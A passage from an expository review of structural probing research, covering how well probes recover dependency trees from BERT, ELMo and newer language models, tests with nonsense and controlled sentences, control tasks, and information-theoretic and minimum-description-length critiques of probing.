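| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

The chain ignores grammar and links each word to the next. It still gets nearly half the edges right because so many English dependencies are between neighbours. The random network has the same capacity as ELMo's first layer but no training. It mixes each word's vector with those of the surrounding words, which is enough to score 59.8. Hewitt and Manning found that its trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. BERT-large's 82.5 is therefore best read as 22.7 points above what the probe can extract from word identity and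 crude context.

The low score for word embeddings is reassuring because it shows that the probe can't parse by itself when the vectors carry no information about word order. The 54.3% for the top word is less reassuring. The top word is usually a verb, and an embedding is often enough to identify a verb.

Scores peaked in the middle layers, which fits other evidence about where syntax is easiest to extract. The trees also took up little of the space. When Hewitt and Manning limited the number of rows in $B$, accuracy stopped improving at 64 or 128, compared with the 768 or 1,024 dimensions of a hidden state. They wondered why ELMo and both sizes of BERT needed about the same number. The trees themselves may be part of the reason, because an exact perpendicular layout of a 50-word sentence takes 49 dimensions in any model.

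If BERT does lay out sentences this way, the layout could help with subject-verb agreement, since the subject is closer to the verb in the tree than any noun that comes between them. In *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt tried four sentences with more and more plural nouns between a subject and its verb. The subject and verb stayed close in the probe's space each time, though the trees had other errors, such as "the" attached to a verb. Hewitt presents this only as an illustration. Other researchers later ran controlled tests with distracting words and nonsense words, and checked whether a probe's trees predict BERT's grammatical behaviour.

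### A parser of the same size

Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, saw no clear reason to invent a new method for extracting syntax when researchers already had parsers. They compared the structural probe with a parser that has the same matrix $B$ and computes distances in the same way. Only the training differs. The parser's loss for a sentence is

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in T} d_B(w_i, w_j) \;-\; \min_{T'} \sum_{(i,j) \in T'} d_B(w_i, w_j)$$

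where $T$ is the correct tree, $T'$ ranges over all possible trees for the sentence and $d_B$ is the distance under $B$. The loss is zero when no tree is shorter than the correct one, whatever the individual distances are.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues tested both on nine languages, using the final layer of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT-base that Google trained on 104 languages. The parser had the higher UUAS in seven of the nine, by 11.1 points in English. The structural probe had the higher distance correlation in all nine. (The scores aren't comparable with those of 2019, because the model, the layer and the treebanks are all different.)

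The chef sentence shows how both results can be true. If the parser learns to put all linked words at one small distance and all other pairs at one larger distance, the minimum spanning tree is perfect. But the distance correlation is poor, because "store" and "ran" are equally far from "was", even though "store" is four edges away in the tree and "ran" is two. When Hall Maudslay and colleagues recomputed all the distances from the predicted trees, the average difference in correlation between the two methods shrank to 0.0006, in the parser's favour.

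Each method did better on the measure that its training resembled. With the same hidden states and the same number of adjustable parameters, a different loss gave much better English trees, so a structural probe's score does not measure how much syntax BERT contains. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively recommend UUAS, because parsing researchers already understand it and nobody had justified using the correlation instead. Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, reply that UUAS alone is insufficient, because a probe can get a perfect score without reproducing the longer distances. UUAS is enough to show that one can extract trees from BERT, but the claim that BERT's geometry mirrors whole trees needs the correlation too.

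### A non-linear probe

There is no obvious reason why BERT should store syntax in a form that suits a linear map. White, Pimentel and colleagues (2021), in *A Non-Linear Structural Probe*, replaced the squared distance with

$$2 - 2\exp\left(-\frac{\|B(h_i - h_j)\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

which has the same number of learned parameters. They also used the final layer of multilingual BERT, and UUAS rose in all six languages that they tested, from 57.96 to 62.77 in English and from 48.52 to 56.96 in Tamil. They concluded that BERT encodes at least part of its syntax non-linearly, and suggested that the formula works well because it resembles the one for attention weights.

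The scores don't support the claim about non-linear encoding. With $\sigma = 1$, the formula turns squared distances of 1, 4 and 9 into 0.79, 1.73 and 1.98. The gaps shrink but the order stays the same, and both the minimum spanning tree and the rank correlation depend only on the order. The matrix $B$ that White and colleagues trained would therefore get exactly the same scores in the ordinary linear probe, so the improvement must come from training, which found a better $B$.

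White and colleagues remark that their formula can't exceed 2 and barely responds to differences between distant words, which suggests that training concentrates on words that are close in the tree. Like the parser, this probe improves UUAS without a matching improvement on longer distances. It had the best distance correlation in only two of the six languages, and in English the correlation fell from 0.738 to 0.721.

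### Shared directions across languages

Chi and colleagues trained structural probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Finnish and Indonesian. Probes trained and tested on the same language averaged a UUAS of 76.8. The left-to-right chain averaged 47.9, and a copy of the network with its original embeddings but random layers averaged 52.9. Layers 7 and 8 gave the best results, and giving the probe more than 64 or 128 dimensions again brought no improvement.

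They then tested each language with a probe trained on the other ten. The average score was 70.4, which keeps about 70% of the gain over the better baseline. Multilingual BERT must therefore encode syntax in partly the same directions for different languages, although its training didn't explicitly require this. The overlap varies a lot between languages. For Chinese, the transferred probe scored 51.3, only 7.1 points above the baseline.

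Word order doesn't seem to explain the transfer. French puts some adjectives before the noun and others after it. Probes trained on languages that nearly always put the adjective first recovered 84% of the French adjective-noun links when the adjective came first and 86% when it came second. Chi and colleagues couldn't rule out that shared wordpieces help with some pairs of languages, but they found some transfer even between languages with few wordpieces in common.

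They also examined whether the transformed vectors reflected types of grammatical relation, which the probe had not been trained to distinguish. For each edge, they subtracted the dependent word's transformed vector from its governor's and plotted the differences with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points onto a plane and keeps close neighbours together. The differences formed clusters that largely matched grammatical relations such as subject and object, with edges from several languages in the same cluster. Some clusters departed from the treebank's labels. Adjectives before and after the noun formed separate clusters, as did definite and indefinite articles, while indirect objects were mixed with direct ones.

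The probe can't have memorised these relations, because its training data contained no labels for them. The evidence is visual, however. It comes from t-SNE plots, which Chi and colleagues acknowledge are hard to interpret, and a plot made with principal component analysis showed no clear trends. They also say that their methods can't show whether these directions affect the network's predictions.

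### Adding the type and direction of each link

A structural probe's space can't distinguish "the cat chases the mouse" from "the mouse chases the cat", since both trees link "cat" and "mouse" to "chases". In *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) used angles to represent the type and direction of each link. They trained a single matrix both to fit the tree distances and to make the difference vectors between linked words point the same way when the relation is the same and at right angles when it is different. To label a new edge, their polar probe finds the relation whose average vector is closest in angle. Whether the edge points along that vector or against it shows which word governs the other.

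These two aims can't both be met exactly. "The chef" and "the store" contain the same relation, so their edges should be parallel, but the perpendicular layout requires right angles. If the edges are parallel, the steps to the two articles cancel, and the squared distance between the articles is 3 instead of 5. The minimum spanning tree can stay the same despite such errors because 3 is far from 1. This may be why Diego-Simón and colleagues found that the polar probe matched the structural probe's UUAS.

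The angles carry a lot of information about relations. The polar probe scored 95% on separating edges of the same type from edges of different types, where chance is 50%. The structural probe scored 74%, less than the 80% for hidden states without any probe, and a polar probe on an untrained network stayed at chance. For BERT-large at layer 16, the polar probe got the link, direction and label all correct for 70.2% of edges. The much newer and larger Llama-2 and Mistral models, with about 7 billion parameters each, scored 62.9% and 60.6%. BERT probably benefits from access to the words on both sides, since a model that reads left to right has to represent "chef" before it reaches "was". *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper, re-examines both kinds of probe on newer models.

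### From phrases to clauses

All these probes recover a finished tree. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) tracked how the tree is built across the layers by combining the structural probe with Tenney and colleagues' expected-layer measure. In "The concert caused a major stir", the links from "caused" to "concert" and "stir", which form the clause, were scored separately from the links inside "the concert" and "a major stir". The study used 50,000 single-clause sentences from Wikipedia, with trees from an automatic parser instead of a treebank.

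In both sizes of BERT, the links inside phrases had lower expected layers than the links of the clause, for all four sentence patterns tested. BERT appears to build small phrases and then join them. Links between a verb and its dependents often span more words than links inside a phrase, so the effect of context length that Slobodkin and colleagues described could account for some of this difference. It probably doesn't account for all of it, because in GPT-2 the two kinds of link had nearly the same expected layers.

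Someya and colleagues also connected the timing to subject-verb agreement, using 1,000 pairs such as "The senators behind the brilliant architect avoid spicy dishes" and the same sentence with "avoids". BERT-base scored the grammatical version higher in 984 pairs and BERT-large in 983. When they failed, BERT-base tended to form the clause too early and BERT-large too late. Someya and colleagues suggest there is a best time for joining the phrases, but this is a guess worth testing on more sentences, since the models failed only 16 and 17 times and showed opposite patterns.

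### Later uses of the method

Researchers still use the structural probe in much the same form. *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026) fits it to large language models and scores each grammatical relation separately. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) limits $B$ to 64 rows and uses the resulting distances to test a different theory of syntax, Minimalism.

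*Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) also applies the method to models trained on audio recordings, comparing the recovered trees with both the true parse and a left-to-right chain. The trees from models trained on speech ended up closer to the true parse, while those from a model trained on other sounds were closer to the chain.

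## Testing structural probes on specially built sentences

Researchers usually test a structural probe on newspaper or web text from the treebank it was fitted to. In such text, several clues often point to the same link. In "The dog chased the cat", "dog" is the subject of "chased", but the two words are also adjacent, and dogs are known for chasing things. A probe could find this link through grammar, proximity or word association, so its score can't show which it used. Hewitt and Manning's left-to-right chain measures how many links proximity alone can recover, but none of their baselines removes the meaning from a sentence.

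### Nonsense words

Noam Chomsky's 1957 sentence "Colourless green ideas sleep furiously" is the standard example of a grammatical sentence that makes no sense. Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, argue that probing studies had neglected the distinction between grammar and meaning, although studies of the words a model predicts had been careful about it. They went further than Chomsky by removing the meanings of individual words, as Lewis Carroll did in "Jabberwocky".

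The test sentences came from an English web treebank, with words randomly replaced by pronounceable nonsense words of the same grammatical form. A plural noun, for example, became a nonsense word with a plural ending. Words such as "the" and "to" stayed, and each sentence kept its original syntax tree. "The chef who runs to the store is out of food" might become "The snave who plomps to the froosk is out of gliff". The replacements covered nouns, adjectives, adverbs and some verb forms, but not past tenses, so some real content words remained.

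Maudslay and Cotterell trained two probes on normal sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa (Facebook's retrained version of BERT). They scored the structural probe by distance correlation, and used UUAS for the parser that Hall Maudslay and colleagues had compared with it a year earlier. Probes that detected only grammar should have done as well on the nonsense sentences as on normal ones.

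All of them did worse. The parser's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the three models. The parser still beat every baseline, and with BERT it scored 20.4 points higher than a baseline that combines static word embeddings with each word's position.

The structural probe kept much less of its advantage on nonsense sentences. Maudslay and Cotterell compared it with a "majority tree", which ignores the words and uses the most common links in training sentences of the same length. BERT's distance correlation was 0.078 above the majority tree's on normal sentences and 0.037 above it on nonsense. RoBERTa's lead shrank from 0.074 to 0.017. The majority tree scores the same on both sets, so the leads shrank only because the models scored lower. GPT-2 scored 0.580 on nonsense, slightly below the left-to-right chain's 0.584.

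These drops overstate how much the probes rely on meaning rather than grammar, because the correct parse of some English sentences depends on meaning. In "She eats the pizza with a fork", "fork" attaches to "eats", but in "She eats the pizza with a mushroom", "mushroom" attaches to "pizza". In "She plomps the snave with a froosk", "froosk" could attach to either "plomps" or "snave", so even a parser with perfect knowledge of grammar would have to guess.

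Nonsense words are also strange input for BERT. The tokeniser probably splits many of them into several wordpieces. For split words, Maudslay and Cotterell gave the probe only the first piece, which may lack the ending that marks a plural or a verb form. This could account for some of the drop. They draw no conclusion about BERT's grammar, and say that a fair test would also train the probes on nonsense, but they had too few nonsense words to do this.

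### Swapping real words for similar ones

A milder test replaces real words with other real words. In *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023) replaced words with synonyms from the lexical database WordNet that had the same part of speech, such as "as" with "because". They limited the number of swaps per sentence, looked for the largest drop in a probe's performance within that limit, and averaged these drops over a dataset. They did this for the structural probe and three simpler tasks: tagging parts of speech, finding the root of the syntax tree and estimating the tree's depth.

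La Malfa and colleagues report that the syntactic information in BERT and RoBERTa is brittle under these swaps, and no less brittle than in static word embeddings. This is surprising because BERT, unlike static embeddings, uses context, and the words around an unusual verb still mark it as a verb. The researchers also found that deeper layers were no more robust than shallow ones.

The result makes it less likely that strange spelling explains the whole drop on nonsense words. But it describes the worst swaps, so it is weak evidence about a typical one. Swapping in a word with the same part of speech can also change the tree, as with "fork" and "mushroom", although using synonyms should make such cases rarer. And BERT's score can drop as much as that of static embeddings while BERT still yields better trees.

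### Grammar against proximity

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, built sentences in which the nearest noun is often the wrong one. They trained structural and polar probes on ordinary web sentences, using layer 16 of BERT-large, Llama-2 and Mistral. They then tested the probes on 80,000 generated sentences of three kinds, each with one to three levels of nesting:

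- Prepositional phrases: "The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves"
- Centre embedding, which puts one clause inside another: "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves"
- Right branching, which adds each clause at the end: "The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves"

Diego-Simón and colleagues checked whether the probe's tree for each sentence contained the link between a subject and its verb. To vary the distance without adding nouns, they also used sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words lowered accuracy by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. They suggest that the polar probe depends less on proximity because it also learns the types of links.

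On ordinary sentences, the probes also got worse for links deeper in the tree, and at depth 10 they did about as well as using raw distances between hidden states without a probe. But proximity mattered more than depth. In a centre-embedded sentence, the innermost subject and verb are the deepest pair but are adjacent ("fox protects"), and the probes found their link more often than those between the outer pairs.

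The polar probe produced more wrong parses than correct ones when even a single prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb. In a sentence like "The keys to the cabinet are big", it tended to link the verb to both "keys" and "cabinet". A tree can't contain a loop, so the two nouns then couldn't be linked to each other. The problem was somewhat less severe for BERT than for the two models that read left to right.

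The probe made more errors when the intervening noun had the same number as the subject, as in "The mouse by the cat moves", and when the verb had the wrong number. It therefore seems to benefit from number agreement, a grammatical clue distinct from the position of words in a tree. By contrast, when a model predicts a verb, an intervening noun with the same number as the subject helps.

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that how unexpected a word was, measured by its surprisal ($-\log p$ of the word given the words before it), had almost no effect on accuracy. They infer that probes should generalise better to nonsensical sentences than to long or deep links. The losses on nonsense words need not contradict this, because an unexpected real word keeps its usual meaning and wordpieces, which an invented word lacks. The probes may therefore cope with the real words in Chomsky's sentence but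 still struggle with the invented ones in Carroll's.

Despite these errors, the probes did far better overall than a baseline that links words only by their distance in the sentence. The bias toward neighbours may also come from the probes' training, since most links in the treebank join adjacent words. Diego-Simón and colleagues recommend training on specially built sentences with longer and deeper links. They also mention that the models may encode syntax non-linearly or may fail to encode some of it.

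### How much of the tree is grammar

Maudslay and Cotterell point out that an undirected tree without labels is a very reduced version of syntax. For a sentence of $n$ words there are $n^{n-2}$ such trees, so a sentence of five words has only 125, and some of these are much more common than others. A probe can gain points by favouring the common ones. If it also had to give the direction of every link and choose among 36 labels, there would be

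$$5 \times 5^{3} \times 36^{4} \approx 1.05 \text{ billion}$$

possible trees for the same five words.

BERT's 20.4-point lead over the baseline on nonsense sentences is the best evidence that probes recover some grammar, because the baseline already has the words and their positions. Maudslay and Cotterell can't rule out that some of that lead comes from a crude mixing of neighbouring words, because, unlike Hewitt and Manning, they didn't include an untrained network among their baselines. Even so, BERT's hidden states probably contain a fair amount of grammatical structure that doesn't depend on familiar words.

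These results make the claim that distances between hidden states mirror whole trees much weaker. The claim requires a good distance correlation, but on nonsense sentences BERT's correlation was only 0.037 better than that of a tree chosen without looking at the words. The controlled sentences also weaken it, because the probes often fail on links between words that are far apart, where a tree is most useful. Nobody can calculate from these results what percentage of the tree is "really" grammar, because the answer changes with the sentences and the score.

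### The choice of annotation scheme

A probe's score also depends on which tree counts as correct. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2020) compared two annotation schemes in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies (UD) links content words directly where it can. In "the dog has chased the cat from the room", it puts "chased" at the top, attaches "room" to "chased", and attaches "from" to "room". Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies (SUD) often places function words above content words. It puts "has" at the top, attaches "from" to "chased", and attaches "room" to "from".

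Kulmizev and colleagues trained distance and depth probes on multilingual BERT, combined their output into directed trees, and measured the percentage of words attached to the correct governor. On average, the probes scored 3 points higher on UD than on SUD at layer 7, and 4 points higher when they used a weighted average of all layers. For Italian and Japanese, the difference was more than 10 points in the middle layers. For Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish, the probes scored higher on SUD, mainly in the lowest and highest layers.

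SUD trees aren't harder to parse in general. A full parser built on fine-tuned BERT attached 89.9% of words correctly under UD and 89.6% under SUD. The gap was almost the same when every treebank was cut to the size of the smallest, so the amount of training data didn't explain it either.

Tree height explains much more. The longest path from the top of a tree to the bottom averages 4.2 links under UD and 5.9 under SUD, where function words add links. UD's advantage was larger in languages whose trees gained more height under SUD, with a correlation of 0.82. The three languages that leaned toward SUD mark many relations with word endings and use few prepositions or postpositions, so their trees are nearly the same height under both schemes.

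This makes it doubtful that BERT itself "prefers" UD. Tests on the controlled sentences later showed that structural probes do badly on deep links, and a probe with this weakness would favour UD, the flatter scheme, whatever BERT encodes. Word association could add to the effect. Links that join only nouns and verbs make up 32% of the links in UD trees and 22% in SUD trees, and such words are easier to predict from each other than a verb and a preposition are.

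### Different structures with the same dependency tree

The sentences "They wanted to annoy him" and "They seemed to annoy him" have identical dependency trees, but generative syntax, the tradition Chomsky founded, gives them different structures. It builds sentences from nested phrases, with extra nodes that match no spoken word, and holds that "wanted" takes a larger phrase after it than "seemed" does. The sentence with "wanted" therefore has more nodes between "they" and "annoy".

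Kennedy (2025), in *Evidence of Generative Syntax in Large Language Models*, used this contrast to test whether a structural probe picks up anything beyond the trees it was trained on. She trained probes on the Penn Treebank for two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Alibaba's much newer Qwen2.5. She measured distances in 33,120 sentences built from six verbs like "want" and six like "seem", leaving out word pairs that the probe had parsed wrongly. The table gives the averages over all eight models.

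| Pair of words | Distance in the dependency tree | Verbs like "want" | Verbs like "seem" |
|---|---|---|---|
| they, annoy | 2 | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| they, to | 3 | 2.86 | 2.74 |
| they, him | 3 | 2.98 | 2.76 |
| annoy, him | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The first three distances are longer for verbs like "want", as generative syntax predicts. The last pair lies entirely inside the smaller clause, where the theory predicts no difference, and Kennedy found none. The probe's distances therefore reflect something the dependency tree leaves out.

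That something could be meaning. In "They wanted to annoy him", "they" refers to the people who do both the wanting and the annoying. In "They seemed to annoy him", "they" has a role only in the annoying, which might be enough to bring "they" and "annoy" closer together. Kennedy accepts that meaning may contribute, and argues that trying to separate it completely from syntax is the wrong goal.

The results for "to" fit the explanation based on meaning fairly well. If the larger phrase caused the difference, "to" should also be farther from "they", because it is inside that phrase. But "to" was farther by a statistically significant amount in only two of the eight models, RoBERTa-large and the larger Qwen2.5, and in neither size of BERT. Kennedy suspects that hidden states capture structure differently for words like "to", which have almost no meaning of their own.

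More kinds of sentences would help decide between the two explanations. In preliminary work, Kennedy compared "What did she see him eat", "What did she expect him to eat" and "What did she think he ate", in which the phrase after the first verb gets larger each time. The probe's distance between "what" and "eat" or "ate" grew in the same order. The number of words between them can't explain this, because the third question has fewer than the second.

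## What a high probe score shows

Suppose a probe trained on one layer of BERT tags 97% of words correctly. The layer may group words by part of speech, so that the probe only had to find the groups. But if the probe can tell which word a hidden state belongs to, it could instead have memorised from thousands of labelled sentences that "chef" is a noun and "ran" is a verb. A weaker probe is less able to memorise words, but it can miss information that BERT stores in a more complicated form.

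Baselines such as an untrained network don't measure how much the probe memorised. Neither do the upper bounds Belinkov lists, such as human performance or an unrestricted model trained for the task.

### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly, by training probes on a task with made-up labels. For part-of-speech tagging, it works like this:

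1. Give every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 in the Penn Treebank, drawing common tags more often. "Chef" might become a preposition and "ran" a determiner.
2. Relabel the treebank so that each word has its random tag wherever it occurs.
3. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with the new labels.
4. Subtract its accuracy on this control task from its accuracy on the real one. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

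Grammar and context don't help with the control task. The probe has to identify the word from its hidden state and output the tag it learned for that word. It can only guess the tags of words missing from its training data, so the highest possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the training set.

Hewitt and Liang built a second control task for dependency prediction, in which a probe identifies the word that governs each word in a sentence. The control task randomly assigns each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

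They ran the experiments on ELMo, not BERT. The table gives accuracies for its first contextual layer. The simplest probe is linear for tags and bilinear for governors, which means that it scores each pair of words with a single matrix. The others are neural networks with 1,000 units in each hidden layer. (Small mismatches in the subtraction come from rounding.)

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity | Real governors | Random governors | Selectivity |
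|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer raised the probe's accuracy on real tags by 0.1 points and on random tags, which it can only memorise, by 21.6. The network was much larger than the real task required. When Hewitt and Liang cut the hidden layer to 10 units, accuracy on real tags fell by only 0.1 points and selectivity rose to 16.6. Training on fewer sentences and penalising large parameters also made tagging probes more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was the most popular way to restrain a probe, mostly didn't help.

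The results for governors are harder to interpret. The neural probes memorised random governors about as well as they found real ones, but they beat the bilinear probe on the real task by 3.3 and 4.9 points. Hewitt and Liang infer that a bilinear function can't extract some of ELMo's information about trees, and they accept that a researcher might prefer a less selective probe here.

Ranking ELMo's layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear part-of-speech probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, at 97.2 against 96.6. But its accuracy on random tags fell more, from 71.2 to 65.2, so its selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer get more help from word identity, which is easier to decode there. The order did not reverse with the bilinear probe for governors, which was both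 more accurate and more selective on the first layer.

Comparing layers by selectivity has a weakness, because a layer could become more selective just by retaining less information about word identity, without encoding grammar any better. The same kind of probe produced both numbers, so the difference between the layers comes from how easily the probe can identify the word, not from its capacity to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) challenges the assumption that only the probe can solve a control task. Its probe, which prompts a language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the study, but another of the study's tests pointed to the opposite conclusion.

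Researchers still use control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) follows the original procedure for part-of-speech tags. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as a baseline for probes in general and takes high selectivity to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property. That conclusion is too strong if selectivity can rise for the reason just given.

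Belinkov noted that it is unclear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, where there is no word to attach a random label to. One answer is to identify a simpler feature that a probe might rely on and randomise the labels with that feature in mind. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for probes that predict whether a hidden state, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will help the model solve a task. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. One control therefore gives a random label to each position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and all 50 of the main probes outperformed this second control.

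### The information-theoretic objection

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe can be too good. They start from the common description of probing as measuring how much information a hidden state $R$ carries about a property $T$, such as a word's tag, and take it literally. The quantity is then the mutual information

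$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before one sees the hidden state, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute $H(T \mid R)$ directly, but a probe gives an upper limit on it. If $H_q(T \mid R)$ is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag, then

$$I(T;R) \geq H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

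Every probe gives a minimum for how much information the representation holds about a linguistic property, and a better probe gives a higher minimum. On this view, researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large it is. Hewitt and Liang asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy, because in terms of information the two are the same.

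They then show that this way of measuring makes probing pointless. By the data-processing inequality, no computation can add information about $T$ to its input. For a sentence $S$, this gives

$$I(T;S) \;\geq\; I(T;\text{BERT}(S)) \;\geq\; I\big(T;\text{BERT}^{-1}(\text{BERT}(S))\big) \;=\; I(T;S)$$

The first step holds because BERT computes its hidden states from the sentence alone. The second assumes that no two sentences share the same hidden states, so the sentence could in principle be recovered from them. Pimentel and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because two vectors of real numbers are extremely unlikely to be identical (they ignore the rounding that computers do). The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal, and BERT's hidden states therefore contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does.

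The argument also applies to any other network that gives different sentences different representations, even one with random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure how well the grammar of an English sentence can be determined from the sentence itself, and would provide no information about BERT.

What one can still measure, Pimentel and colleagues argue, is how much the context of a word adds. They use a control function $c$, which replaces a hidden state with a vector that depends only on the word's identity. The gain is

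$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T \mid c(R)) - H(T \mid R)$$

"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimated, for eleven languages, how much more information multilingual BERT's hidden states give about a word's part-of-speech tag than a control, the static word embeddings of fastText. For each estimate, 50 neural probes were trained and the best was kept. In English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits with no representation, 0.39 given the fastText vector and 0.23 given BERT's hidden state. BERT's gain over fastText was therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial 3.61. The largest gain was 8.8%, for Korean, and in six languages the estimate was below zero, down to −4.2% for Turkish. For dependency labels, which depend more on context, the gain was positive in every language, from 1.2% for Turkish to 12.2% for English.

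Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes at most 12% more about syntax than a simple baseline. The gain looks small because they divide it by the total uncertainty, most of which the word alone already removes. For English dependency labels, BERT cut the uncertainty that fastText left by more than half, from 1.00 bits to 0.45. For English part-of-speech tags, it cut the remaining uncertainty by about 40%.

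The negative estimates show a problem with the method. A hidden state can't contain less information than the identity of the word, since one can recover the word from it. The probes must therefore have failed to extract information that was there, even though Pimentel and colleagues searched for the best ones they could train. They acknowledge this and leave a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction" to future work.

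They also criticise control tasks, arguing that these resemble no natural linguistic problem because a lookup table with no trained parameters solves them perfectly. They add that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is an important part of knowing a language. The choice between the two kinds of control may matter less than these criticisms suggest. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) found, both in theory and in experiments, that randomising the labels and randomising the representations are equivalent.

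In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) accept the proof that BERT adds no information to a sentence, but they draw a different conclusion from it, that probing should not aim to estimate mutual information at all. Mutual information does not account for the work needed to extract information. By this measure, an encrypted document contains as much information about its topic as the original, though readers would still prefer the original because they don't have to break a code to read it. Similarly, BERT may do useful work by making grammar easier to extract from a sentence.

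### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed a way to measure how hard it is to extract a property. In their example, Alice and Bob both have the hidden states of a treebank's words, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the hidden states make the tags easy to predict, a short message is enough.

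With $K$ possible tags and no other knowledge, each one costs $\log_2 K$ bits. If Alice and Bob share a trained probe, a tag costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to it. But Bob can't train a probe before he has some tags. Alice therefore sends them in blocks, and after each block both of them train identical probes on everything sent so far. They use these to encode and decode the next block. The total length of this "online code" is

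$$L = t_1 \log_2 K \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{S-1} \log_2 p_{\theta_i}\big(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}} \mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\big)$$

where $x$ stands for the hidden states, $y$ for the tags, $S$ for the number of blocks and $t_i$ for the number of tags sent by the end of block $i$. The probe $p_{\theta_i}$ has trained on the first $t_i$ of them.

In an invented example, 80 words each have one of four tags, and the tags are sent in blocks of 10, 10, 20 and 40. The first block always takes 2 bits per tag. If the hidden states group the words by tag, the probe learns quickly, and the later blocks might take only 1, 0.5 and 0.25 bits per tag. If the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them one word at a time, and the bits per tag might fall only to 2, 1.5 and 1.

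| Block | Number of tags | Bits, real tags | Bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 4 | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Total | 80 | 50 | 110 |

Without a probe, the message would take 160 bits. Probes trained on all 80 words might reach the same accuracy on both sets of tags, but the code for the random tags is still more than twice as long as the code for the other set, because the probe needed more examples to learn them.

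Voita and Titov applied this to the tagging experiment on ELMo, using the probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 is the word embedding without context, and the code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

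At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, which makes sense because only the real tags can depend on context. The code lengths give the more sensible result that word embeddings encode parts of speech better than random tags, whereas accuracy alone would suggest the opposite.

A second version of the method measures the probe's size directly. Alice sends the probe's parameters along with the tags, using fewer bits for parameters whose exact value matters little, and training removes units that take more bits to send than they save. For real tags at layer 0, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49, compared with 214 and 137 for random tags. The two versions gave similar code lengths, so measuring effort by the amount of data or by the size of the probe seems to make little difference.

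Code lengths were also more stable than accuracy. Voita and Titov tried ten sizes of neural probe at layer 0. Accuracy was higher for the random tags with eight of them, but the code for the random tags was longer with all ten. When they repeated the main experiment with different random seeds, whether layer 1 or layer 2 had the higher accuracy depended on the seed, but layer 1 always had the shorter code.

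The method also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly. With another set of tags, probes scored 97.8 on ELMo's first layer and 95.7 on a version with random layers above the embeddings, but the code lengths were 192,000 and 294,000 bits.

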